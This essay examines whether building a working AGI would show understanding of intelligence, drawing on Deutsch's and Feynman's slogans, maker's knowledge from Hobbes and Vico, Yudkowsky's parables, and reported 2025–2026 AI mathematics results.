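# Would building a working AGI show that we understand intelligence?

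## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists disagree about whether people must understand intelligence before they can build such a machine, and whether building one would show that they understand it. David Deutsch, a quantum physicist at Oxford, stated a strong position in two sentences of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

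On page 154 he gave a test for anyone who claims to have explained consciousness, or any other computational task: *If you can't program it, you haven't understood it*. A program is a list of instructions that a computer can carry out without help, so an explanation passes the test only if it leaves no gaps for a sympathetic listener to fill in. On page 163 he wrote that the field of artificial intelligence had made no progress because nobody understood how creativity works, and that "Once that has been solved, programming it will not be difficult."

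On his website, Deutsch cites the same page but gives the test as "If you haven't programmed it, you haven't understood it." A person who could write the program but never has would pass the version with "can't" but fail this one. Everyone else who has a good theory but no working code would fail it too. Taken literally, the stricter wording would mean that nobody could understand intelligence until an AGI existed. That is hard to reconcile with page 163, where the understanding comes first and the programming afterwards, so "can't" is probably the better guide to what he thinks.

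Deutsch's test resembles an older line by another physicist, Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The line was on Feynman's blackboard at the California Institute of Technology when he died in 1988, as shown in the Caltech Archives photograph *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988).

### What Feynman meant by "create"

The biologist Christina Agapakis, in Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, says Feynman's line is the quotation of his that synthetic biologists, who engineer living systems, repeat most often. She connects it with an engineer's "drive to make". In 2010 Craig Venter put a slightly wrong version into the first working synthetic genome. According to *Entropy?* (2017), the inscription read "What I cannot build, I cannot understand", and Venter believed he was quoting Feynman literally.

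"Build" is probably the wrong word, since Feynman was a theorist and, as Agapakis points out, people associate theoretical physics more with creating equations than with creating stuff. Better evidence comes from remarks on studying that Heras (2017), then an undergraduate, collected in *How to teach me physics*. Feynman described his own method as trying "to understand something by creating it", by which he meant taking a hint about which direction to go, not remembering the details, and working those out himself. Laurie Brown, a former pupil, recalled that creativity to Feynman "meant working things out from the beginning". Heras adds that he understood special relativity better once he had derived, in a different form, the Lorentz transformations, the equations that relate the measurements of two observers in relative motion.

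Another line on the same blackboard fits this reading. *Quote of the Day* (2016) gives it as "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved", an ambition more natural for somebody who wants to rederive old results than for somebody who wants to make new objects. This evidence is not conclusive, because Heras chose his quotations to support a style of teaching and the lines on the blackboard come with no explanation. Still, "create" most likely meant deriving a result afresh.

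### Each slogan and its converse

Both slogans follow a reasonable enough pattern, which a bookcase can illustrate. Someone who really understands why a bookcase stands up can build one that stands, given planks and tools. So someone who has planks and tools but can't build one doesn't really understand why a bookcase stands up.

Someone who has never thought about bookcases can build one from a flat-pack kit without understanding why it stands. They follow the drawings and nail a thin board across the back. If asked what the board is for, they may well guess that it hides the wall, but it keeps the frame from leaning sideways and folding up.

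In symbols, let U be "these people understand the thing" and B be "these people can build it". Both slogans have the form

not-B → not-U

which is logically the same as U → B: where there is understanding, there is the ability to build. The converse is B → U, that whoever can build a thing understands it. The flat-pack case is B without U. It breaks the converse and leaves the slogans untouched. On a physics mailing list, some ten years after *Physics Today* printed Feynman's line, a contributor named Cary put the point as a question: "Does it follow that one understands whatever he/she can create?" It doesn't follow. It might be true all the same, for AGI if not for bookcases, but then it needs an argument of its own.

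One could object that the bookcase's real maker is the kit's designer, who knew about the back panel, and not the person who put it together. That's a fair reply, but it shows that the converse depends on nobody being able to get a working bookcase by copying, luck or blind trial and error. If all of those routes were closed, a standing bookcase would be excellent evidence that its builder knew why it stands.

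Whether the converse is true also depends on what "creating" means. If it means deriving every step afresh, the converse is close to a truism, because someone who has worked out a result from the start and can retrace the steps has most of what people mean by understanding it. Feynman evidently believed the converse in this sense, since he studied that way. If creating means building something that works, as in Venter's version, the converse is a substantial claim and quite possibly false.

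*AI-GAs* (2019) compares two routes to general AI: people assembling it by hand, and people writing an algorithm that generates it for them. The paper quotes Feynman's line and then moves to its converse, "We understand by building", a shift that is easy to miss. But one sentence earlier, it predicts that the automatic route would probably produce a complex machine "whose inner workings we do not understand". The two statements are compatible only if "building" means the manual kind, where people take the machine apart, rewire it and learn to put it together piece by piece. So on the paper's account, having a working general AI would not be enough to show that we understand intelligence.

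Brett Hall also switches to the converse, but more subtly, in Naval's *If You Can't Program It, You Haven't Understood It*. He quotes Deutsch's test and explains that, for AGI, it means "we can't program it because we don't understand this idea of general intelligence." The "because" changes the test's meaning, though the sentence sounds like a paraphrase. It makes the missing understanding the obstacle, so that without understanding there can be no program (not-U → not-B), which is the contrapositive of the converse. Hall may be right, but his claim doesn't follow from Deutsch's test.

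*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century version of the question, in which the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" His wording is ambiguous, but it suggests that passing the test shows understanding and failing it shows a lack of understanding. This is fairly plausible for a mechanical model, since the modeller has to choose the parts and decide how they push on one another.

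A weaker and more believable claim is that people learn about something by building it. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Joshua Barretto, who advises people to build their own wheel because they will learn more about wheels that way than from a thousand books. He is probably right, but a person can learn a lot about wheels and still lack a theory of them.

### Three claims about AGI

For AGI, the thing to understand is general intelligence. A theory of general intelligence would be an account of what makes a system generally intelligent, good enough to say which systems are and why. With that in hand, three claims come apart:

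- Nobody can build an AGI without first having a theory of general intelligence.
- Anybody who had such a theory could build an AGI cheaply.
- A working AGI would show that its makers have such a theory.

Deutsch claims that a theory must come first, for reasons to do with how minds create explanations, and that the theory would be enough. He makes both claims on page 163, where he attributes the lack of progress to the missing theory and says the programming will be easy once somebody has it. The test on page 154 is weaker, because it ties understanding to the ability to program without implying that the programming will be easy.

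If it is strictly impossible to build an AGI without a theory of intelligence, then any working AGI proves that its makers had one. But this proof depends entirely on that impossibility, which the machine itself might refute. Suppose a laboratory builds a working AGI and nobody on the staff can say what makes it intelligent. Someone convinced that a theory must come first would have to reply that the machine isn't really an AGI, or that the staff know more than they can put into words. Most other people would conclude that a theory wasn't necessary.

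Makers might also start with no theory and find one in the course of the work, as Barretto's wheel-builder does on a small scale. They would then have understanding by the time the machine worked, though not when they began. Makers who do have a theory may be wrong about whether it is the reason their machine works.

### Programs, weights and trained networks

Deutsch's word "program" hides a further difficulty, because people now produce programs in two very different ways. Consider one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A person who knows the rule can write it down: multiply by 1.8 and add 32. The other way starts from a formula with blanks,

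F = w × C + b

where w and b are weights, numbers that begin at arbitrary values, say 1 and 0. An automatic procedure then runs through examples. For 100 degrees Celsius the program gives 100 and the right answer is 212, so the procedure nudges both weights in whatever direction shrinks the error. After enough examples w settles near 1.8 and b near 32. Nobody told the program the rule, although here anyone can read it off the two numbers.

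A trained network is a much larger program of this second sort. It chains together many such sums, with simple steps in between, and its behaviour depends on weights that the procedure adjusted on data. Large networks have billions of weights, and working out a rule from them is a research problem. *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?* (2022) makes the same distinction between older AI, which has strict and clearly defined rules, and systems whose parameters come from data. The paper is mainly about whether a machine can grasp meanings, which is a separate question from whether the people who made the machine understand intelligence.

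In a loose sense, the makers of a trained network have programmed it, since they wrote the training procedure, chose the data and can produce the finished program again. In a strict sense, they programmed only the training procedure, which then set the weights. On the loose reading, a laboratory could pass Deutsch's test for intelligence by training an AGI it couldn't explain. He presumably wouldn't accept that, since on page 163 he has in mind people who find out how creativity works and then write it into a program.

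"AGI" is also ambiguous. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a discussion of an essay by Deutsch, describes it as "machines that think like people", which could mean machines that do what people do or that do it in the way people do. The definition by range of intellectual work covers only what the machine does. Deutsch's own definition is stricter. He takes an AGI to be a machine able to create new explanations, and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) he wants people to leave such a machine free to conjecture. He also doubts that anyone can define AGI properly yet. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III* he argues that without a theory of AGI nobody can prove anything about it, because "You can't prove something about something that you can't define." The definition by range of work avoids this problem by describing performance without specifying its cause. It also leaves room to ask what a working AGI would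 show. If the definition required the right inner workings, nobody could call a machine an AGI without already having the theory, and the question could hardly arise.

### Maker's knowledge

The belief that making something brings knowledge of it is far older than computers. Philosophers call it maker's knowledge, and one descendant is what the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues call makeism, the view that remaking cognition in a computer would explain it. Thomas Hobbes used the older idea in 1656 to sort the sciences. He held that knowing something scientifically means knowing its actual causes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes' Philosophy of Science* explains that he thought makers learn these by attending to their constructions as they create them. Someone who draws a circle with a pencil on a taut string knows that the string kept every point equally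 far from the centre. An observer of nature has only the effects to work back from, and can propose possible causes but never establish the actual one. On Hobbes's view, watching one billiard ball set another moving, even under a microscope, gives us no idea of the one causing the other's motion. The encyclopedia recounts that he therefore admitted only two fields as sciences in the full sense, geometry, since we draw the figures, and civil philosophy, "because we make the commonwealth ourselves".

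Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, turned the idea into a general principle in 1710: "the true is precisely what is made". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)* explains that, on this view, only God can know nature, because God made it, while people can know the civil world because they made it. It cautions that Vico did not confine human truth to human products. *The New Science of Giambattista Vico* traces to St Augustine the half of the principle that matches Feynman's line, that only its creator can fully understand a thing. The other half is the converse, that makers can know what they have made, and Vico's argument for it is that they are its cause. He also applied the principle to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* reports his objection to Descartes that "the mind does not make itself" and so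 does not know how it makes itself. By that reasoning, introspection will never reveal how intelligence works, and somebody who made a mind might be better placed to know. But Hobbes might well have grouped people who train neural networks with the observers of billiard balls rather than with his geometer, who draws every line of the figure, because they leave the weights to a procedure and then study what comes out.

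## The argument that a theory of intelligence must come first

Deutsch would go further than Hobbes. He thinks that people who leave the weights to a procedure won't end up with an AGI to study at all, because nobody can make one without first knowing how minds create explanations. He argued this in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon of which Oxford Martin School (2012) carries an abridged version, and again in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He doesn't number his premises, but they come to roughly these:

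1. Computation is universal, so AGI is possible.
2. General intelligence is the ability to create explanatory knowledge, meaning knowledge of how and why something is so.
3. Nobody can specify that ability as a list of correct outputs.
4. Evolving or training a program towards a test of the ability requires a judge that already has it.
5. So what is missing is an epistemology, a theory of knowledge, that tells us which algorithms can create explanations.

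The last of these is really the conclusion, and a good deal depends on whether the other four leave a way around it.

### Emulating a brain

Deutsch uses "the universality of computation" to mean that a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate everything the laws of physics require a physical object to do, in as much detail as anyone likes. He says this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does.

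The philosopher John Searle objected that people once used steam engines and telegraphs as metaphors for the mind, and that the computer may be no better. Deutsch replies that universality isn't a metaphor, since it follows from known physics. *Why no AGI?* raises the subtler doubt that universality may not reach as far as Deutsch supposes, because purposes and meanings belong to a different level of description, and no description of how atoms are arranged covers every possible vehicle or game. It's right that vehicles can't be defined by their atoms, but Deutsch doesn't need to define them that way. If a person can recognise a vehicle, a detailed enough emulation of that person can too.

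That answer creates a problem for Deutsch's argument. If emulating a brain would be enough, people could in principle build a thinking machine by scanning a brain and copying it neuron by neuron, without knowing how it creates anything. He might call the result a copied person rather than an artificial one. But it would do the full range of intellectual work that people can do, so it would be an AGI on the broader definition, and its makers would have built it without a theory of intelligence.

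### Explaining and predicting

Deutsch's main target here is induction, the supposed process of deriving theories from repeated experience by assuming that the future will be like the past. His counterexample is the calendar. He had seen thousands of times, without exception, that the year began with 19. When it first began with 20, he wasn't surprised, because he understood how people number years and could predict when the pattern would break. He adds that only a tiny part of thinking is about prediction.

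Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed this at length in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. One of them said that 80 per cent of thinking is prediction, which is presumably a guess. A better objection was that the calendar example gives the learner too little information. People encounter dates along with language, arithmetic and much else, not in a bare column, and a learner with all of that would expect 2000 after 1999.

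Another commenter brought up Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight

2^(−ℓ)

so that each additional ten bits cut a program's weight about a thousandfold. A short program that counts upwards fits the years to 1999 and gives 2000 next. A program that counts upwards and then jumps back to 1900 fits equally well but has to be longer, so it gets less weight. Nothing in this method assumes that whatever has always happened will go on happening.

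Going by the 2019 essay, Deutsch would reply that revising probabilities in the light of evidence "cannot generate novel guesses" and can only fine-tune existing ones or choose among them. This objection doesn't apply to Solomonoff's ideal method, which starts with every computable hypothesis and so needs no novel ones. But nobody can run that method, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including some that never stop. Any version that runs on a real computer has to select which hypotheses to try, and how people do that is more or less what Deutsch wants explained.

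### The dark-matter program

A customer who wants a program to convert temperatures can specify the correct output for every input. Deutsch contrasts this with ordering a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen matter that physicists infer from its gravity. If the customer gave the programmers a list of acceptable explanations and the program later produced one of them, it wouldn't have met the order. The explanation wouldn't be new, because the customer must already have created it to write the list. Only an algorithm that can create new explanations would do, and writing that algorithm is the job the customer wanted done.

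The LessWrong commenters argued that people don't need a list if they can check candidates. A program could generate hypotheses, work out what each implies, discard those that conflict with existing data and propose experiments to test the rest. Generating hypotheses at random would be hopelessly slow, but experience with similar problems could guide the program, as it guides a chess grandmaster. "Creativity is just search," one of them wrote. Another replied that this is like calling dark matter "just physics", which is correct but doesn't explain what dark matter is.

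In 2019 Deutsch conceded part of this, describing the quest for understanding as a search problem in a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively. But he denies that the search has a fixed objective. A physicist who sets out to explain dark matter may conclude that there isn't any and that the accepted law of gravity is wrong. Scoring a program on how well it explains dark matter would not lead it to that conclusion unless its designers had foreseen that answer and allowed for it.

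Trained networks raise a different difficulty for the premise. Nobody lists the correct output for every input, yet a network can give good answers to inputs that appear nowhere in its examples. Deutsch answers that training depends on a testable objective, while an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", so the technique of setting an objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped". He therefore objects to the scoring as well as to the missing list. But a program trained to meet an objective can gain abilities that the objective doesn't describe. A network scored only on predicting the next word of a text can pick up grammar and some arithmetic. Deutsch would need a further reason to rule out explanation as a similar by-product.

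### Who judges the candidates?

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and copies the better ones with random changes. To evolve a thinking program this way, one would score programs on how well they think. The usual proposal is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. Deutsch points out that the judge has to be able to think, so nobody can automate the test without already knowing how to write an AGI.

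Deutsch considers a huge internet project in which a program improves its thinking by talking to volunteer human judges. He objects that this assumes a program is closer to being a person the longer its judges stay unsure whether it is one, and he sees no reason to expect that. His objection seems fair, because a program could keep judges unsure for longer just by getting better at small talk.

Natural evolution is much harder for Deutsch to deal with. As one commenter put it, "we have one case of it working", and in that case nobody was judging or trying to pass the Turing test. Deutsch's own account of human origins adds to the difficulty. He argues that the benefits of innovation can't have shaped the human brain, because people hardly innovated at all for hundreds of thousands of years. Instead, they benefited from preserving cultural knowledge, such as how to make clothes and campfires,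 by imitating others, and imitating complicated behaviour takes creative guesses about what the other person is trying to do. So if Deutsch is right about prehistory, selection for faithful copying produced minds that can create explanations, without testing for explanations as such.

He discusses repeating this with a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual environment. He writes that if it succeeded, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because we don't know how to get that outcome without vast suffering, or how to keep the evolved minds from settling into a culture that suppresses all new ideas. These serious objections to trying the experiment don't show that it would fail.

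### The theory Deutsch asks for

Deutsch concludes that the field needs a breakthrough in philosophy: a theory of how brains create explanatory knowledge, which would define which algorithms have that ability "without ever running them as programs". He writes, in a line quoted in the blog post *Aeon Magazine* (2014), that trying to do without such a theory is "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". "Needs" is too strong, because copying a brain or using evolution might also produce an AGI. His premises support the narrower claim that nobody can order an AGI from programmers by specification, as they would a temperature converter.

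The criterion is compatible with what he wrote in 2019, that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it won't eventually think, "short of running it". An engineer can prove from a circuit diagram that a computer is universal without switching it on, but there is no general method of telling whether an arbitrary program on that computer will ever stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Similarly, a theory might show that a program can create explanations without showing which ones it will create.

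A related theorem, proved by the mathematician Henry Rice in 1953, does limit what the theory could deliver. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial property of input-output behaviour. If creating explanations is such a property, then even a perfect definition of it won't provide a test that works on every program. We could use the theory to check programs that people wrote with it in mind, and still be unable to check one whose workings are hard to follow. A trained network with billions of weights may well be such a program.

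Several LessWrong readers agreed that AI needed better algorithms but saw no reason why philosophers should supply them. One called the remaining work "very much engineering work". Deutsch answers that engineers need to know what they are engineering. He holds that knowledge grows as Karl Popper described, by conjecture and criticism, and that without Popper's epistemology "one cannot even begin to guess what detailed functionality must be achieved". He admits that accepting Popper won't by itself provide the solution, though he suspects, from the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, that the solution can't be very difficult.

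Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, tries to turn this programme into definitions. He agrees with Deutsch that a lack of theory, and not of data, holds AGI back. His main definitions are these:

- Knowledge is information that helps to cause its own persistence, by copying or retention.
- Explanatory knowledge is knowledge that comes out of conjecture, criticism and error correction, supports reasoning about what would happen if things were different, and accounts for observations by positing unobserved mechanisms.
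- Intelligence is any measure of how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence is any measure of the ability to use it.
- An AGI is a non-biological system capable of creating and improving explanatory knowledge without bound.

By these definitions, natural selection creates knowledge in DNA without any intelligence, and many current AI systems count as highly competent but not very intelligent.

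Thomas backs the verdict on current systems with an argument about what training can change. A language model's architecture 𝒜, its vocabulary 𝒱 and the maximum length L of the text it can take in together fix a family of possible models

ℋ(𝒜, 𝒱, L) = { p_θ : θ ∈ Θ(𝒜) }

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probabilities that a model with those weights gives to the next piece of text. Training moves θ around inside the family and never enlarges the family. A pocket calculator is an extreme case, with a family of one. Thomas thinks a general intelligence has to be able to change its own space of hypotheses, because some of its errors will be ones that no hypothesis in the old space could correct.

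This argument probably proves too much. A general-purpose computer has a fixed set of instructions and can still run any program that fits in its memory, so a fixed boundary at one level doesn't imply a fixed stock of ideas at another. If it did, a brain with a fixed anatomy might also be limited to a fixed stock of ideas. Thomas calls his definitions conventions that may be useful to a future theory, and doesn't claim to have found the theory Deutsch wants. He also accepts that no test of AGI can be definitive.

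### Calculators without a theory of addition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, reached a similar conclusion without drawing on Popper. In *Artificial Addition* (2007), he imagines a world where people add by instinct, much as they see, with no idea how they do it. Engineers build calculators by storing a large table of sums for numbers between zero and one hundred, which experts enter by hand. The calculators return an error when asked to add two hundred and two hundred. The best experts estimate that a calculator won't add as well as a twelve-year-old for at least a century.

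Everyone has a plan for doing better. Some want to store more facts, or have the machine gather them by observing sets of apples or reading the web. Others would evolve an adder, wait for a computer as powerful as the brain, or scan a brain and simulate the circuits that do the adding. Another suggests neural networks, since people can train them without knowing how they work. None of these people tries to find out what addition is. An engineer who knew how to add digits and carry could replace the table with a few lines of code.

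Yudkowsky concludes that a machine that plays back sums people gave it can't generate new ones, and that people who lack a basic insight will do almost anything to avoid looking for it. He comes close to Deutsch's position when he writes, "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

The parable persuades partly because its readers already know that addition has a short rule. Whether intelligence has one is a large part of the disagreement. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later essays observed that some systems are just a mass of details and can be mastered only by mastering the details. Yudkowsky replied that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them in reasonable time are different questions. That is true, but the parable assumes that such insights exist. It also treats the neural-network plan as one more evasion, yet that plan has since worked for addition,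 at least on a small scale. Networks have learned from examples to add numbers they had not been trained on, and researchers then had to study the weights to find out how.

The later essay, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), is more careful. It lists five ways in which people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- buy a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the best neural-network algorithms on it;
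- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet;
- enter an enormous number of common-sense facts;
- duplicate a brain part by part;
- evolve an AI with a huge amount of computing power.

Yudkowsky then concedes that the last two would eventually work, although evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. This concession gives up the strict claim that a theory must come first. He still argues that people who don't know how their AI works can't expect it to do anything good, and that the lack of insight makes everything "difficult and tedious and annoying". He compares them with alchemists, who memorised libraries of things one could do with acid and didn't think of themselves as lacking chemistry.

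Commenters replied that people do build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has greatly strengthened that reply. Yudkowsky didn't include the supercomputer plan among those that would eventually work, but AI companies went on to do much the same thing. They raised a lot of money, bought a lot of computing power and ran the best available network on it. People still argue about whether the results are anywhere near AGI, but the results are certainly better than either essay would have led a reader to expect.

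In fairness to Yudkowsky, the companies did have some relevant knowledge. Computing power alone wasn't enough, and researchers had to find network designs that learn efficiently. But knowing how to make networks learn didn't amount to a theory of intelligence, and some of that knowledge came before even the theory of learning could explain it. One reader of *Artificial Addition* was puzzled that, according to statistical learning theory, a learner must have limited complexity to handle new cases, while the brain has about 10¹² synapses and handles them very well. Engineers met much the same puzzle in large networks, and they kept building before anyone had an agreed solution. Yudkowsky's complaint about prediction still holds, since a network can perform well for years without its makers being able to say what it will do next.

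### "No progress whatever"

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Turing would have been. Better AI programs don't automatically count against this. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin summarise a talk whose points include "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." If Deutsch means that no achievement by an AI could ever be relevant, no AI program could refute the claim, but it is uninteresting. To test the claim, one has to ask whether any program has created a new explanation, which Deutsch takes to be distinctive of people.

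Programs have come closest in mathematics. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, the model worked under competition time limits without internet or other tools, three former olympiad medallists graded its proofs, and OpenAI said it hadn't trained the model specifically for the olympiad. This was impressive, but the people who set the olympiad already had a solution to every problem, like Deutsch's customer with the list.

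That doesn't apply to open problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some problems are to solve even approximately, and an answer to the free group factor problem, which specialists in operator algebras had been unable to settle since the 1940s.

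According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, whereas OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used a large swarm of agents. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions two exceptions to the standard procedure, one about the Riemann zeta function and one about the Hodge conjecture, and adds that people edited the write-up of the zeta result for readability.

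Mathematicians outside OpenAI have confirmed very little of this so far. The best available check is Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that the day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. OpenAI warns that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

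News reports disagree about whether anyone independent has vouched for the rest. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the breakthroughs were "confirmed by" an advisory group of mathematicians, while International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account is more likely, because Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the group's job as advising AI companies on how to present and release results, which is different from refereeing them.

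Separately, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget, advises treating any claim that a single agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the result. Lean can't verify such a claim because it checks only the proof, not where the proof came from. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts either. If a prompt contained the key idea, the person who wrote it deserves much of the credit for any resulting explanation.

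Even if most of the proofs are correct and the model found them more or less unaided, they may not be new explanatory knowledge, because some proofs explain why a theorem is true and others only establish that it is. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the resulting number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the number's prime factors must be missing from the list. Anyone who follows this can see why no finite list could be complete. By contrast, the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map used a computer to work through well over a thousand configurations. It convinced most mathematicians that the theorem is true but left many of them wondering why. Lean would accept either kind of proof, so the 42 per cent measures how many of the proofs are correct, not how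 much they explain.

Read literally, Thomas's definitions would exclude even Euclid's theorem about primes, because it doesn't account for observations by positing unobserved mechanisms. Deutsch's 2012 essay is less restrictive, and includes understanding "why there are infinitely many prime numbers" among the things only brains can do. By that standard, a correct new proof that shows why something is true should count as a new explanation, whoever or whatever wrote it. It would be surprising if several hundred families of results, covering number theory, operator algebras and statistical physics, included no such proofs, but someone still has to read them to check.

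Deutsch could still say that the machine didn't choose its problems. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and not about turning prompts into output. He also accepts a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in which a machine has to explain, among other things, why it picked its problem. OpenAI picked these 4,000 problems for the model. That is a reasonable ground for denying that the model is an AGI, but a weak one for saying that there has been no progress. A doctoral student who solves a problem suggested by a supervisor has still created something. If even a few of the manuscripts hold up and explain anything, Deutsch's phrase "no progress whatever" was a poor guide to what the field was about to do.

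His claim that a theory must come first is stronger, because mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A Lean checker can verify a proof almost perfectly without being able to invent an interesting one. Physics has no equivalent checker for theories of dark matter. A computer can check whether a hypothesis fits the data, but it's easy to produce hypotheses that fit the data and explain nothing, and nobody has written down a rule for excluding them.

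## Whether a correct theory would make AGI cheap to build

Deutsch expects that programming an AGI would be easy once somebody had written down such a rule and the rest of the theory he asks for. The strongest version of this claim is that, with the right idea, a small program on ordinary hardware would be an AGI. Deutsch doesn't go quite that far in his 2012 essay, where he says only that the answer "cannot be all that difficult".

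A correct theory could make the program for an AGI short and still leave the AGI expensive to build, because the program might need a lot of computing, or a lot of data and teaching. For example, a competent programmer could write a perfect chess program in a few hundred lines. It would try every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards from the results. The program would be correct, but nobody would ever see it finish, because there are far more possible games than atoms in the observable universe. Another short program might run quickly but be useless until someone gives it a library's worth of text to learn from.

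### The DNA argument

In the Oxford Martin School version of the essay, Deutsch bases his expectation of a short answer on biology. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information for how to do it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that "just a single idea" may stand between us and the breakthrough, though it will have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

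We can put a number on this. DNA is a text in four letters, and Discover's *The 2% Difference* puts the gap between the two species at tens of millions of them. The consortium that published the first draft of the chimpanzee genome in 2005 counted about 35 million single-letter differences among roughly 3 billion sites. That is one difference every 86 letters or so. To record them all, we could list the distance from each difference to the next, which takes about 7.9 bits on average with an efficient code, and then say which of the three other letters appears there, which takes about 1.6 bits:

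35,000,000 × (7.9 + 1.6) ≈ 330 million bits ≈ 41 megabytes

A few minutes of video take up more space. The figure relevant to Deutsch's argument should be even lower, since about half the changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage after the split, and most of the rest probably have no effect.

But counting single letters leaves out stretches of DNA that one species has and the other lacks, or has in a different number of copies. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo and colleagues (2025) sequenced the genomes of six ape species completely, including repetitive regions missing from earlier drafts. Depending on which species they compared, between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of a genome had no simple one-to-one match in the other. Humans and chimpanzees are near the bottom of that range. Storing an eighth of the human genome letter by letter, at two bits each, would add just under 100 megabytes.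 That is an overestimate, because much of this material consists of repeats and extra copies, which can be compressed. Including this DNA might therefore triple Deutsch's number, which would still be far too small to undermine his argument.

A harder objection to the argument is that the 40 megabytes measure only how much evolution had to add to an ape to get a person. If a web browser with millions of lines of code won't start because one bracket is missing, adding the bracket fixes it, but nobody would conclude that a browser is a one-character program. Engineers can't start from an ape, because nobody knows how to build one.

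Deutsch replies that ape cognition is different in kind from human cognition and much simpler. He cites Richard Byrne's work on gorillas, which Deutsch takes to show that apes pick up useful behaviours from one another without understanding what they are for. If so, the parts of the human brain that we share with apes might contribute nothing that programmers couldn't easily supply. But natural selection builds on what is already there, so human explanation very likely uses abilities that apes also have, such as memory, vision, a sense of space and the ability to follow what others are doing. It might not work without them.

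The argument can also be made without comparing humans to chimpanzees. The whole human genome, at two bits a letter, comes to about 750 megabytes, including the instructions for the rest of the body. This is an upper limit on everything that our DNA encodes, whether or not we share it with chimpanzees, and it's still a modest size for a piece of software. But 750 megabytes could hold a very large number of ideas, so the figure doesn't support the guess that only one is missing.

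A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and fewer than two extra rounds of doubling among the cells that give rise to neurons would be enough to triple the number of neurons. A change like that takes hardly any DNA. If it accounts for most of what distinguishes us from chimpanzees, then the small genetic difference between the two species is evidence for scaling, the idea that ape-like intelligence could become human-like by running much the same program on a bigger machine. Deutsch could reply that elephants have larger brains than people but haven't developed physics, although an elephant's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, contains fewer neurons than ours. The genetic evidence alone doesn't favour a single new idea over scaling.

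### What the genome leaves out

A genome can't produce an intelligent adult by itself. An egg cell has to read it, the proteins fold through ordinary chemistry, and the brain then spends about twenty years among people who talk to it. Alan Turing allowed for this upbringing in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Even if the mechanism were small, someone would still have to educate the program.

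Culture probably accounts for a lot of what Deutsch attributes to 40 megabytes of DNA. The programmer John Carmack, who co-created Doom and Quake and later turned to AGI, says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack* that animal intelligence is closer to human intelligence than many people like to think, and that culture makes the gap look bigger than it is. If he's right, part of the difference is in libraries, schools and other people's heads. Deutsch would say that people had to create the culture first, which is true, but it took a great many people a very long time. A newly built AGI could skip that work only if somebody gave it the results.

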